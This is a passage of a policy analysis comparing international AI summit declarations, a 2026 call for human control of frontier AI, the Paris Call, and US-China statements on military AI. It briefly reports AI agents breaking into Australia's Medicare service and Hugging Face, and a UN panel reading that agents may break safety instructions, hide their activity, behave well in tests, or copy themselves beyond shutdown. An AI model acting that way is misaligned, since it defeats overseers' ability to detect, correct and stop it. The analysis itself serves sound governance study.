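- Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. In Seoul the companies had committed not to go ahead in the extreme case, without a "may".
- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.
- Safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.
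- Some companies appeared to have weakened their commitments without a clear justification. The Seoul text allows changes but requires public reasons for them.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their own frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. By May 2025 only a few companies, notably Anthropic and the UAE's G42, had committed to let an outsider check.

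The Seoul commitments may have mattered more as a template. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both call for similar frameworks. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation in California, but a voluntary promise still became a legal duty there within about sixteen months.

It is less clear that the summits' wording caused this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and those inspired the commitments made there. The British government had pressed companies to publish safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit. Governments and companies were borrowing from each other, so California legislators could have copied Anthropic's policy rather than a summit declaration.

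### The network of institutes

The leaders in Seoul also agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Six months later, in San Francisco, institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China and India, the two most populous countries to sign at Bletchley Park, are not members.

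The founding statement, in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and helping more countries take part. Each paragraph contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members may test models together, as they did with AI agents in 2025, and share results from domestic tests, but they don't have to.

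In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI. MLex reported it under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The American and British institutes had already dropped the word from their own names.

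The work continued, as it had in Britain, and in summer 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on good practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as a document for independent testers that covers how to choose a benchmark, get a model to perform at its best, and keep results comparable. France's institute added that testers short of money and time should start by asking what decision the test will inform and which result would change it. The members plan to work on agents next.

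The network's work would help a buyer in Nairobi compare a test from Singapore with one from London, but it is much less than the ministers promised in Seoul. Although the network can improve how people measure a dangerous capability, no two governments have agreed on how much of it is too much.

### Paris: two refusals

France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and invited a much larger group. EU governments received the text, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), three days before the summit opened. Its priorities were access, an open and ethical approach, jobs and the environment. It reduced safety to a short passage in which governments commended the work of Bletchley Park and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to reliable information.

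The UK said it agreed with much of the declaration but objected that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't do enough on "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found it hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following the US.

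The United States declined to give reasons, according to the Law Gazette, so the best available guide is Vice President JD Vance's speech that day. Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and wanted growth to come before safety. DW also reports a warning that cheap technology from authoritarian states would chain a country to "an authoritarian master". China was among the signatories, and the declaration's title contained "inclusive" and "sustainable", both unpopular words in Trump's White House. If both governments meant what they said, Britain thought the text was too weak, while the United States thought it was too restrictive.

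Some safety advocates shared the UK's objections. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked countries not to sign the declaration because it found the text vague and unambitious, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

### New Delhi: "voluntary" ten times

Press reports at the close of the New Delhi summit gave 88 endorsers. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92: 90 countries, the EU, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes Russia, Iran, China, the UK and the United States.

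The declaration has a preamble, seven thematic sections and a conclusion, in under a thousand words. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and "non-binding" three times. Each section leads to an initiative that the governments "take note of" or "recognize".

| Section | Main initiatives | Status in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Voluntary and non-binding |
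| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI | Voluntary |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks, with a guidance note | Voluntary and non-binding; the note is voluntary |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Voluntary and collaborative |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge | Voluntary and collaborative |
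| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers, and a playbook | The principles are voluntary |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI, and a playbook | The principles are voluntary |

Lawyers would consider most of this repetition unnecessary. According to Fife, one such statement is normally enough, and nobody could mistake taking note of a playbook for a legal obligation. The repetition makes more sense as reassurance for governments that were nervous about signing.

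The words "control", "oversight", "risk" and "safety" don't appear in the declaration, and it contains nothing about loss of control or dangerous capabilities. The word "capabilities" appears twice, once about public awareness of what AI can do and once about pooling research. The closest thing to a warning is in the section on trust, where the governments say it is important to deepen their understanding of "potential security aspects". They then recognize "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that leave room for innovation.

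The governments promised to work towards a shared understanding of how AI "could be made to serve humanity". This is less firm than the invented clause "AI shall serve humanity", which scored zero at the start of this comparison.

### Why the United States signed this one

The White House doesn't appear to have published a reason for endorsing the leaders' statement, and its delegation had sounded reluctant to sign. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told the other delegations not to join international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed national self-determination. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) notes that he spoke just before the statement was expected.

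Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) infers from the declaration's soft wording that the Trump administration may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. That seems right but incomplete. The declaration also explicitly respects "national sovereignty" and contained nothing for Vance to object to.

Commerce probably helped, since a text about wide and affordable access to AI suits a country that wants to supply it. Kratsios had come to New Delhi to promote a programme for exporting American chips, cloud services and models, with new finance for developing countries and technical volunteers from the Peace Corps. He also argued that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" isolates developing countries, so the American case against regulation had come to resemble the Indian case for access.

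Britain's signature is the odder one, because it objected in Paris to weak treatment of governance and national security, and the New Delhi text mentions neither. By its own standard it should have refused again. The UK made the same choice as the United States in both years, which makes Downing Street's denial harder to believe, though two summits are weak evidence of a pattern.

### Did the longer list weaken the wording?

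One possible explanation is the larger number of signatories. A sentence on human oversight that 29 signatories can accept may be too much for 92, particularly when Russia, Iran and the United States all have to agree to it.

But the wording doesn't closely track the number of signatories. The Seoul leaders' declaration had the fewest and has no sentence on control, while the Bletchley Park declaration had nearly three times as many and includes one. The UN General Assembly, a much larger group with 193 member states, also agreed on the word "safe" when it adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI by consensus in March 2024.

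Of the 28 countries that warned of "issues of control" at Bletchley Park, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi text, as did the EU. So most of the original signatories accepted the new wording, regardless of what the newer signatories wanted.

Two other changes fit the dates better. The first is who hosted, because the host writes the first draft. The hosts went from a British government worried about catastrophe to a French one courting investors and an Indian one seeking access. The second is the change of US president between Seoul and Paris. After that, any host that wanted an American signature had good reason to avoid safety language. France used only a little of it and didn't get the signature. Governments that still wanted to write about human control needed a smaller group, and 22 countries formed one in September 2026.

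### Access first, or safety first

India was the first country of the Global South to host the series, and it had a serious argument for putting access first. Most countries don't build frontier models, and Brookings describes a widespread fear of being excluded by cost, regulation, or systems that don't fit local needs. A model that works well only in English is of little use to an Indian farmer who needs advice in one of the country's 22 official languages. A summit about catastrophe, with only 28 countries invited, could look like a meeting of the technology's owners to discuss restricting access to it. India admitted some 300,000 people to its summit, which S. Krishnan, the senior official at its technology ministry, called a deliberate effort to democratize the event.

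Access may even be a condition for safety, because a government without computing power or trained staff can't test a model, even if it has signed declarations on testing.

Those who wanted safety commitments reply that the two aims never conflicted. The Bletchley Declaration covered both the digital divide and catastrophic harm. Countries that import their AI are also badly placed when it fails, because they can't inspect the developer or fine it. Australia, a rich country with a capable government, learned three months late that an AI agent had broken into its health service, and a poorer country might never find out about such a breach. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had called in Paris for "governance and standards" to manage the risks, according to The Wire.

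The New Delhi declaration is a disappointment even on India's terms. Governments that drop safety to concentrate on access should at least promise some access, but the declaration contains no computing budget, no number of people to train and no date by which anyone will have access. Fortune (2026) judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", and the investment came from outside the declaration.

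### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" has returned, but the priorities do not include human control. The government set them in August, before the September call by 22 countries, and left room to adapt them.

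Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the CERN physics laboratory until 2025, is in charge of carrying out the plan. Organising the summit will cost nearly 6 million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and sponsors may not influence the agenda or the political results. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, promised to build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits (Schneider, in *From New Delhi to Geneva*). This will require diplomacy because the first and fourth have little in common. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

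### Framing and score

All four declarations use the stewardship framing. The Bletchley Park declaration also raises a concern about control that belongs to the supremacy framing, and the Seoul declaration contains a trace of the coexistence framing. By New Delhi, the governments presented themselves as stewards of access and growth and no longer described the dangers they were protecting people from.

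| Commitment | Specific duty? | Named party? | Legal force? | Date, budget or threshold? | Consequence? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul companies, control: hold back a model whose severe risks they can't contain | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Seoul companies, evaluation: assess severe risks before deployment | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Seoul companies, oversight: publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 3 |
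| Seoul ministers, control: develop shared thresholds for severe risks | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Bletchley governments, evaluation: develop tools for safety testing | No | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| Network, evaluation: work towards common testing practices | No | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| Paris governments, oversight: continue work on AI transparency | No | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| New Delhi governments, all three kinds | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |

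The series therefore scores 2 for control, 2 for evaluation and 3 for oversight, all because of the commitments companies made in Seoul. The strongest of these accompanied a leaders' declaration that doesn't mention human control, so a summit's main text is a poor guide to what people agree beside it. A generous coder would add a point for control because the commitments require thresholds, but each company picks its own and could set it too high to be reached. The same coder might give New Delhi a point for evaluation because the Trusted AI Commons will collect benchmarks, but nobody is required to run them.

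## The September 2026 declaration that AI must stay under human control

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Its central sentence, "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control", is about as plain a statement of human supremacy as any group of governments has signed. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which had more signatories, didn't contain the word "control". The September signatories promised almost nothing, however, and their most specific requests are for companies based mainly in countries that didn't sign.

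### Twenty countries, not twenty-two

Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, described 22 countries adopting a declaration that AI must stay under human control. This is the same document, since the date, the two leading countries and the central sentence all match. The number is slightly off. The text on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 names under it, but two of them are Finland's president and prime minister, and a third is Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries at the launch:

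- Nordic and Baltic: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway
- Rest of Europe: Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain
- Middle East and Central Asia: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates
- Africa: Kenya, South Africa
- Elsewhere: Australia, Canada, Singapore

A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number at 21 countries plus the Commission, so either another country had joined or one of the counts was wrong. "Adopting" is also misleading because it suggests a vote, whereas the leaders published a joint statement, which others may still endorse.

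None of the 20 signatories is home to a company that builds the world's most capable models. Canada, home to Cohere, and the Emirates, home to G42, qualify under a looser test that counts any company that signed the Seoul safety commitments. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed the declaration.

China's absence is the most interesting, because its own 2023 Initiative demands, in nearly the same words as the appeal, that AI always remain under human control. Beijing is also open to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and the appeal proposes to work through the UN. China may not have wanted to join a text that others had drafted, or perhaps nobody asked it to sign.

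France's absence is also odd. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron had discussed AI regulation with Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, in the weeks before the declaration. Yet France had not signed, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted in its headline. Macron may have preferred a text of his own, and he got one seven weeks later.

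Carney needed less persuading. Støre told Zeff and colleagues that he texted Carney about the plan and that Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." An agreement reached that quickly probably covered the principle but not a budget.

### Who has to do what

| Part of the text | Who should act | What they should do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central sentence | Nobody named | Keep AI under human direction, oversight and control | What control means and who secures it |
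| Point 1 | Companies | Write transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation | Who makes the tests mandatory, and what follows a bad result |
| Point 2 | Governments and regional organisations | Coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to expertise | Deadlines and money |
| Point 3 | UN member states | "Explore creating" an institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models pass capability thresholds | Which thresholds, and who sets them |

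The signatories didn't define "control", but their launch statements help a little. In the press release published by the President of the Republic of Finland, Stubb wanted people in the driver's seat, and Støre said development must go at a pace that lets people keep control. Støre's idea is more demanding because it implies that somebody may have to slow down. The appeal mentions pace only as a worry of "leading scientists and executives", and none of its three points is a request to slow down. The quoted phrase is a fair description of who was behind "Pacing the Frontier", a July statement in which more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they might be close to automating AI research, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

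The word "mandatory" in point 1 is less strict than it looks, because companies are supposed to write the protocols, and a company can drop a test it has made mandatory for itself. Only a government can oblige a company to test a model against its will. The signatories are governments and could have written "we will require", but in the operative part they "welcome" recent initiatives and "call for" three things.

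Point 2 comes closest to a promise because the signatories are among the governments it addresses. Shared incident reports would help them. Australia, for example, whose prime minister signed, had just learned of the Medicare breach three months late.

Point 3 is the most ambitious and the most heavily qualified, since states would only explore creating a body with certain capabilities. Stubb went further in the press release and encouraged UN members to act so that such institutions exist. Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, and Zeff and colleagues compare the effort to the early nuclear arms treaties. But those treaties restrained the countries that had nuclear weapons because those countries signed them. An AI inspectorate without the United States and China would have few frontier laboratories to inspect.

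### The week at the General Assembly

The leaders timed the appeal for the week when heads of government gather at the UN in New York. On the same Monday, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief about the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The panel defines loss of control, much as the EU's Code does, as a situation in which people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or stop an AI system that acts on its own. A regulator could build a test on this definition, which the appeal lacks.

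The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, explained that loss of control needs a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. All three had now come together outside a laboratory. The panel then gave two readings of the incident:

- People overlooked basic cybersecurity, and safeguards are improving more slowly than the models. Better isolation and monitoring would then go a long way.
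- Current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. Safeguards designed today might then fail against agents that understand them and plan around them.

The second reading is why the panel wrote that the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling". It is also a problem for the appeal's main remedy, because an agent that is good at hiding its activity may behave well in a test before deployment. The panel was careful not to predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as a reason to relax.

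On Tuesday the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address, according to Aguirre. China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he also proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He can't make AI laboratories slow down, so his proposals depend on governments.

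The United States, the most important of those governments, refused the same day. In his speech to the Assembly, President Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He wanted to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", although he also promised to watch it closely. Støre complained to Zeff and colleagues that he heard Trump treating victory over China as the only thing that matters.

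Control dominated the news that week, but other leaders also said a good deal about stewardship and national ambition. Macron wanted governments to be able to audit models themselves instead of relying on "a handful of private actors", and said France would take part in the race to build them. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused technology companies of bypassing the UN and its panel. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, talked mainly about sharing the benefits of AI and offered to host a global AI hub.

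On Wednesday, company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. Aguirre reports that they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The briefing did not bind any state. The Council can adopt binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution. Six days later, Amodei and OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which has no common testing standard.

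### What the UN bodies can and cannot do

The panel and its sister body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, are the most likely candidates for the "existing international mechanisms" that point 3 would build on. The General Assembly created both bodies in a resolution of 26 August 2025. The UN traces their mandate to the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, which member states agreed to in 2024.

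The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and write a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They may also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects, such as the one on Hugging Face. They can't enter a laboratory, demand a company's logs, set a standard or tell a government what to do. Their mandate also excludes military AI.

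The Global Dialogue is a meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss the panel's findings and compare their experience. The resolution scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Countries without a safety institute can raise their concerns there, but the Dialogue can't pass binding rules or check whether anyone follows voluntary ones.

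These limits made the two bodies easier to create. They also mean that the institution in point 3 would be new, because neither the panel nor the Dialogue can verify anything, and convening states at a capability threshold would require someone to measure capabilities first.

The panel's authority depends on its reputation, which came under attack within days. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The brief's unflattering treatment of OpenAI doesn't rule out donor influence, because some early backers of both companies were worried about AI risk themselves and might have welcomed a stern brief.

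Bengio may well be right, but he is connected to several of that autumn's warnings, which is a simpler reason not to count each one as separate evidence. He co-chairs the panel, leads the scientific report that began at Bletchley Park, and founded LawZero, a research group that supported the next declaration.

### The Paris Declaration

The clearest follow-up so far is a later declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Élysée has published online. It came out of a meeting Macron hosted on 9 November with some 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. It lists the September appeal among the efforts it builds on, along with the Seoul commitments and three other initiatives.

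The official list on Government.nl has nine countries. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had already signed the September declaration. The other four were Sierra Leone, France, Japan and the UK, and the last three were among the large countries that hadn't signed in September. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, so the list may have changed as signatures came in. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part without signing. Google, Meta and China didn't sign either.

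The Paris Declaration doesn't repeat that AI must remain under human control, and it presents loss of control as one risk among several. But its promises are more specific than anything in the September text:

- Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down model operations, including during training and internal use.
- Participants agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a public collection of them.
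- Governments commit to confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without retaliation.

The shutdown promise goes further than the White House accord, which OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. But it covers only operations "within their control", so it wouldn't apply to a model that had copied itself onto somebody else's computers. This is a large gap, because people would most want to shut a model down in that situation. The promise on outside evaluation is even weaker and uses the word "appropriate" twice in one sentence. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

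National measures are harder to connect to the September appeal. Eight of the 20 countries that signed it belong to the EU, where the AI Act, which predates the appeal, requires developers to test the most capable models and lets the Commission order a model's withdrawal. Those governments had therefore gone further in law than in the text they signed. This autumn Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner, repeated the appeal's central sentence word for word. In November, Information Age reported that the Australian government was planning an AI crackdown because of the Medicare breach.

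Eleven weeks is too short for most parliaments to pass a law or most treasuries to change a budget, so it is too early to judge whether the signatories are acting on the declaration.

### "What does an appeal change?"

Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the week's calls for coordination but wanted "practical solutions". He listed four: licences that make companies guarantee a system is safe before they develop or release it, liability for harm (criminal liability for executives in serious cases), a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, and a ban from a country's market for companies that fail basic safety requirements.

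A country without AI laboratories can still regulate AI companies. It can license what they sell there, let its courts award damages, and keep a product off its market, though it could prosecute an executive only if that person came within reach of its police. The usual excuse, that such a country has nothing to regulate, holds for the third item, since Norway can't halt research in California, but is much weaker for the others. A developer could easily skip any one of these countries, but not twenty countries and the Commission acting together. However, they would give up useful tools while the ban lasted, including tools that help defend hospitals against attack.

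An interviewer from Norway's public broadcaster raised the same criticism, asking the digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). He more or less conceded the point, but said that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it had, because a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier.

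A fuller defence is that shared wording has to come first. Countries can't exchange incident reports until they agree on what an incident is, and a government that has publicly endorsed mandatory testing will find it harder to vote against such testing later. California enacted a close counterpart to the Seoul commitments within 16 months. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a less encouraging precedent, because states took 18 years to turn it into a covenant on civil and political rights and another 10 to bring that covenant into force.

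The wording was not new, which weakens this defence. Chinese diplomats had been using it since 2023, and 28 countries had warned about "issues of control" at Bletchley Park. By September 2026 the signatories already had plenty of shared wording and could have added a date for requiring the tests.

Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects instead that governments of the Global South are only watching while American companies regulate themselves. Kenya and South Africa signed the appeal, and the signatories asked for expertise in all regions. But Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria did not sign, and neither the appeal nor the Paris Declaration specifies who will pay for that expertise.

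### Framing and score

The September appeal uses the human supremacy framing more openly than any other international text in this comparison except China's Initiative. Its line about access to AI's benefits adds some stewardship framing. The Paris Declaration mainly uses the stewardship framing.

| Commitment | Specific duty? | Named party? | Legal force? | Date, budget or threshold? | Consequence? | Score |
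|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September appeal, control: AI must remain under human control | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| September appeal, evaluation: companies test models before deployment | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| September appeal, oversight: governments share reports of serious incidents | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Paris Declaration, control: developers can shut down their models | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
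| Paris Declaration, evaluation: publish results in a standard format | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Paris Declaration, oversight: governments offer channels for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |

The appeal scores 0 for control, the subject of its title, because its central sentence assigns no one a task. The Paris Declaration uses milder language but scores 2, partly because developers took part and could make commitments about their own systems. The appeal's 2 for evaluation is generous, because the companies that would have to run the tests didn't sign it. A coder who counted only the signatories' promises would give it 0 for evaluation too.

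## United States and China: human control of nuclear and military decisions

Neither the United States nor China signed the September appeal or the Paris Declaration. Their leaders have made narrower statements to each other about nuclear weapons, AI incidents and military decisions. Both countries want to lead the world in AI, so these statements help show whether countries competing for dominance can also commit to human command over machines.

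| Meeting | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | 维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, which means the same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | The two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |

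### Lima: the decision to use nuclear weapons

Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Pacific economies. According to the separate accounts published by their governments, both leaders affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The United States had already committed to human control of nuclear decisions before the Lima meeting. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In 2023, members of Congress proposed a ban on funding autonomous nuclear launches. In December 2024, a month after Lima, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions"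 to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

China had not made this promise publicly before. Two months earlier, at a conference on military AI in Seoul, it had declined to endorse a declaration with a similar clause. It may have preferred to make the promise directly to the United States and receive the same one in return.

The Lima wording covers less than the American policy does. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. His job was to report attacks, not to decide whether to retaliate. An AI system could take over that job without breaching the Lima statement, because a human leader would still make the decision, perhaps within ten minutes and based on a false report. The American policy, which also covers "informing" a decision, would require a human in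 Petrov's job too.

### Washington: a dialogue and an incident channel

Donald Trump and Xi returned to AI in 2026. Their officials held talks in September, shortly before Xi's state visit, and when the visit ended the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements together. They are nearly identical, except that the White House used "SI" throughout, following Trump's renaming of AI.

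*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's State Council used "AI" in its version, published a day later. The difference is harmless as long as American law defines the two terms in the same way. If the United States later reserved "super intelligence" for the most capable systems, China would count an accident with a less capable system as an incident, but the United States would not.

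Neither term helps much while "incident" is undefined, and Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the American fact sheet doesn't define it. Before the summit, US negotiators had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. If an American company's agent escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might well take this for an American attack. With a working channel, Washington could tell them that it was an accident and identify the computers the agent had reached, though Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it.

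A crisis channel also depends on both sides answering. In February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Trump and Xi seem to have had this problem in mind, since they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

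The White House set a limit on the dialogue almost immediately. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. The channel therefore lets the two countries exchange messages but gives neither the right to inspect the other's laboratories or armed forces.

### Shenzhen: has China confirmed it?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at some length, and the promise shrinks as he goes on:

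1. Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
2. SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
3. Neither country should start a "major military operation" unless a human is involved.

The first version would cover a decision to fire at a single drone, while the last covers only the launch of a large operation, which no army is likely to leave to software anyway. The first is also oddly worded, since it describes the machine as making the decision and the human as taking part.

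China's official account doesn't confirm any of the three. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is broader than Bessent's version because it covers all AI, and its verb is stronger. But it is Xi's recommendation rather than an agreement, and it doesn't mention the armed forces. The same account uses "agreed" elsewhere, for a plan to improve relations, so the drafters could have used the word here too.

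The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation. Xi may have agreed in conversation to something that neither side wrote down, and Chinese officials may take "under human control" to include the army. Bessent may also have overstated what was said, since he was presenting the agreement as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could settle the matter in writing.

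The rivalry continued. On Monday of the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips it rents in data centres abroad. Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead but that this had "nothing to do with" the military understanding. He has a point, because two countries can compete to build better weapons and still both prefer that those weapons be used only on human orders.

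### What each phrase asks of a commander

Governments have no agreed definitions of "human control", "human in the loop" and "human involvement", but the ordinary meanings of these terms imply quite different requirements. Suppose a drone is patrolling a front line, and its software identifies a truck outside a village as a missile launcher and recommends a strike.

| Phrase | What the commander must do | What it still allows |
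|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Play some part, such as ordering the patrol that morning | The software picks the truck and fires by itself |
| Human in the loop | Approve this strike before the drone fires | Approval within two seconds, on the software's word |
| Human control | Understand what the drone will attack, limit where and when it may do so, and be able to stop it | A strike within those limits that nobody approved separately |

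Human involvement is plainly the weakest. Almost any weapon meets it, because somebody switched it on.

The other two are harder to compare. A commander who approves 80 strikes an hour is in the loop for each one but has no time to check whether the truck is a milk tanker. The radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions from an AI had far more time and were not under fire. A commander who sends the drone for 20 minutes over a stretch of sea where they know there are only warships has a good deal of control without approving any particular shot.

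The International Committee of the Red Cross uses "meaningful human control" for the demanding version of human control. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects to autonomous weapons because their users probably "will not know who or what will be struck". By that standard, a commander who presses a button has meaningful control only if they can foresee the result.

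### What the two armed forces already require

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it rewrote in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't ban such weapons or require a human in the loop. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve most of them twice, once before formal development and again before troops receive them.

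The directive exempts some weapons from senior review, such as guns that defend a crewed ship against a sudden barrage of missiles. This is sensible, because a sailor could not approve each shot quickly enough. But if "involved" in the Shenzhen understanding means that a human approves each shot, the US Navy would have to switch off some of its defences, and if it means only that a human activated the gun, the understanding adds nothing to the directive.

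China has not published a comparable directive, so outsiders know less about what its commanders must do. It has told other governments which weapons it considers unacceptable. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it listed five characteristics:

- The weapon is lethal.
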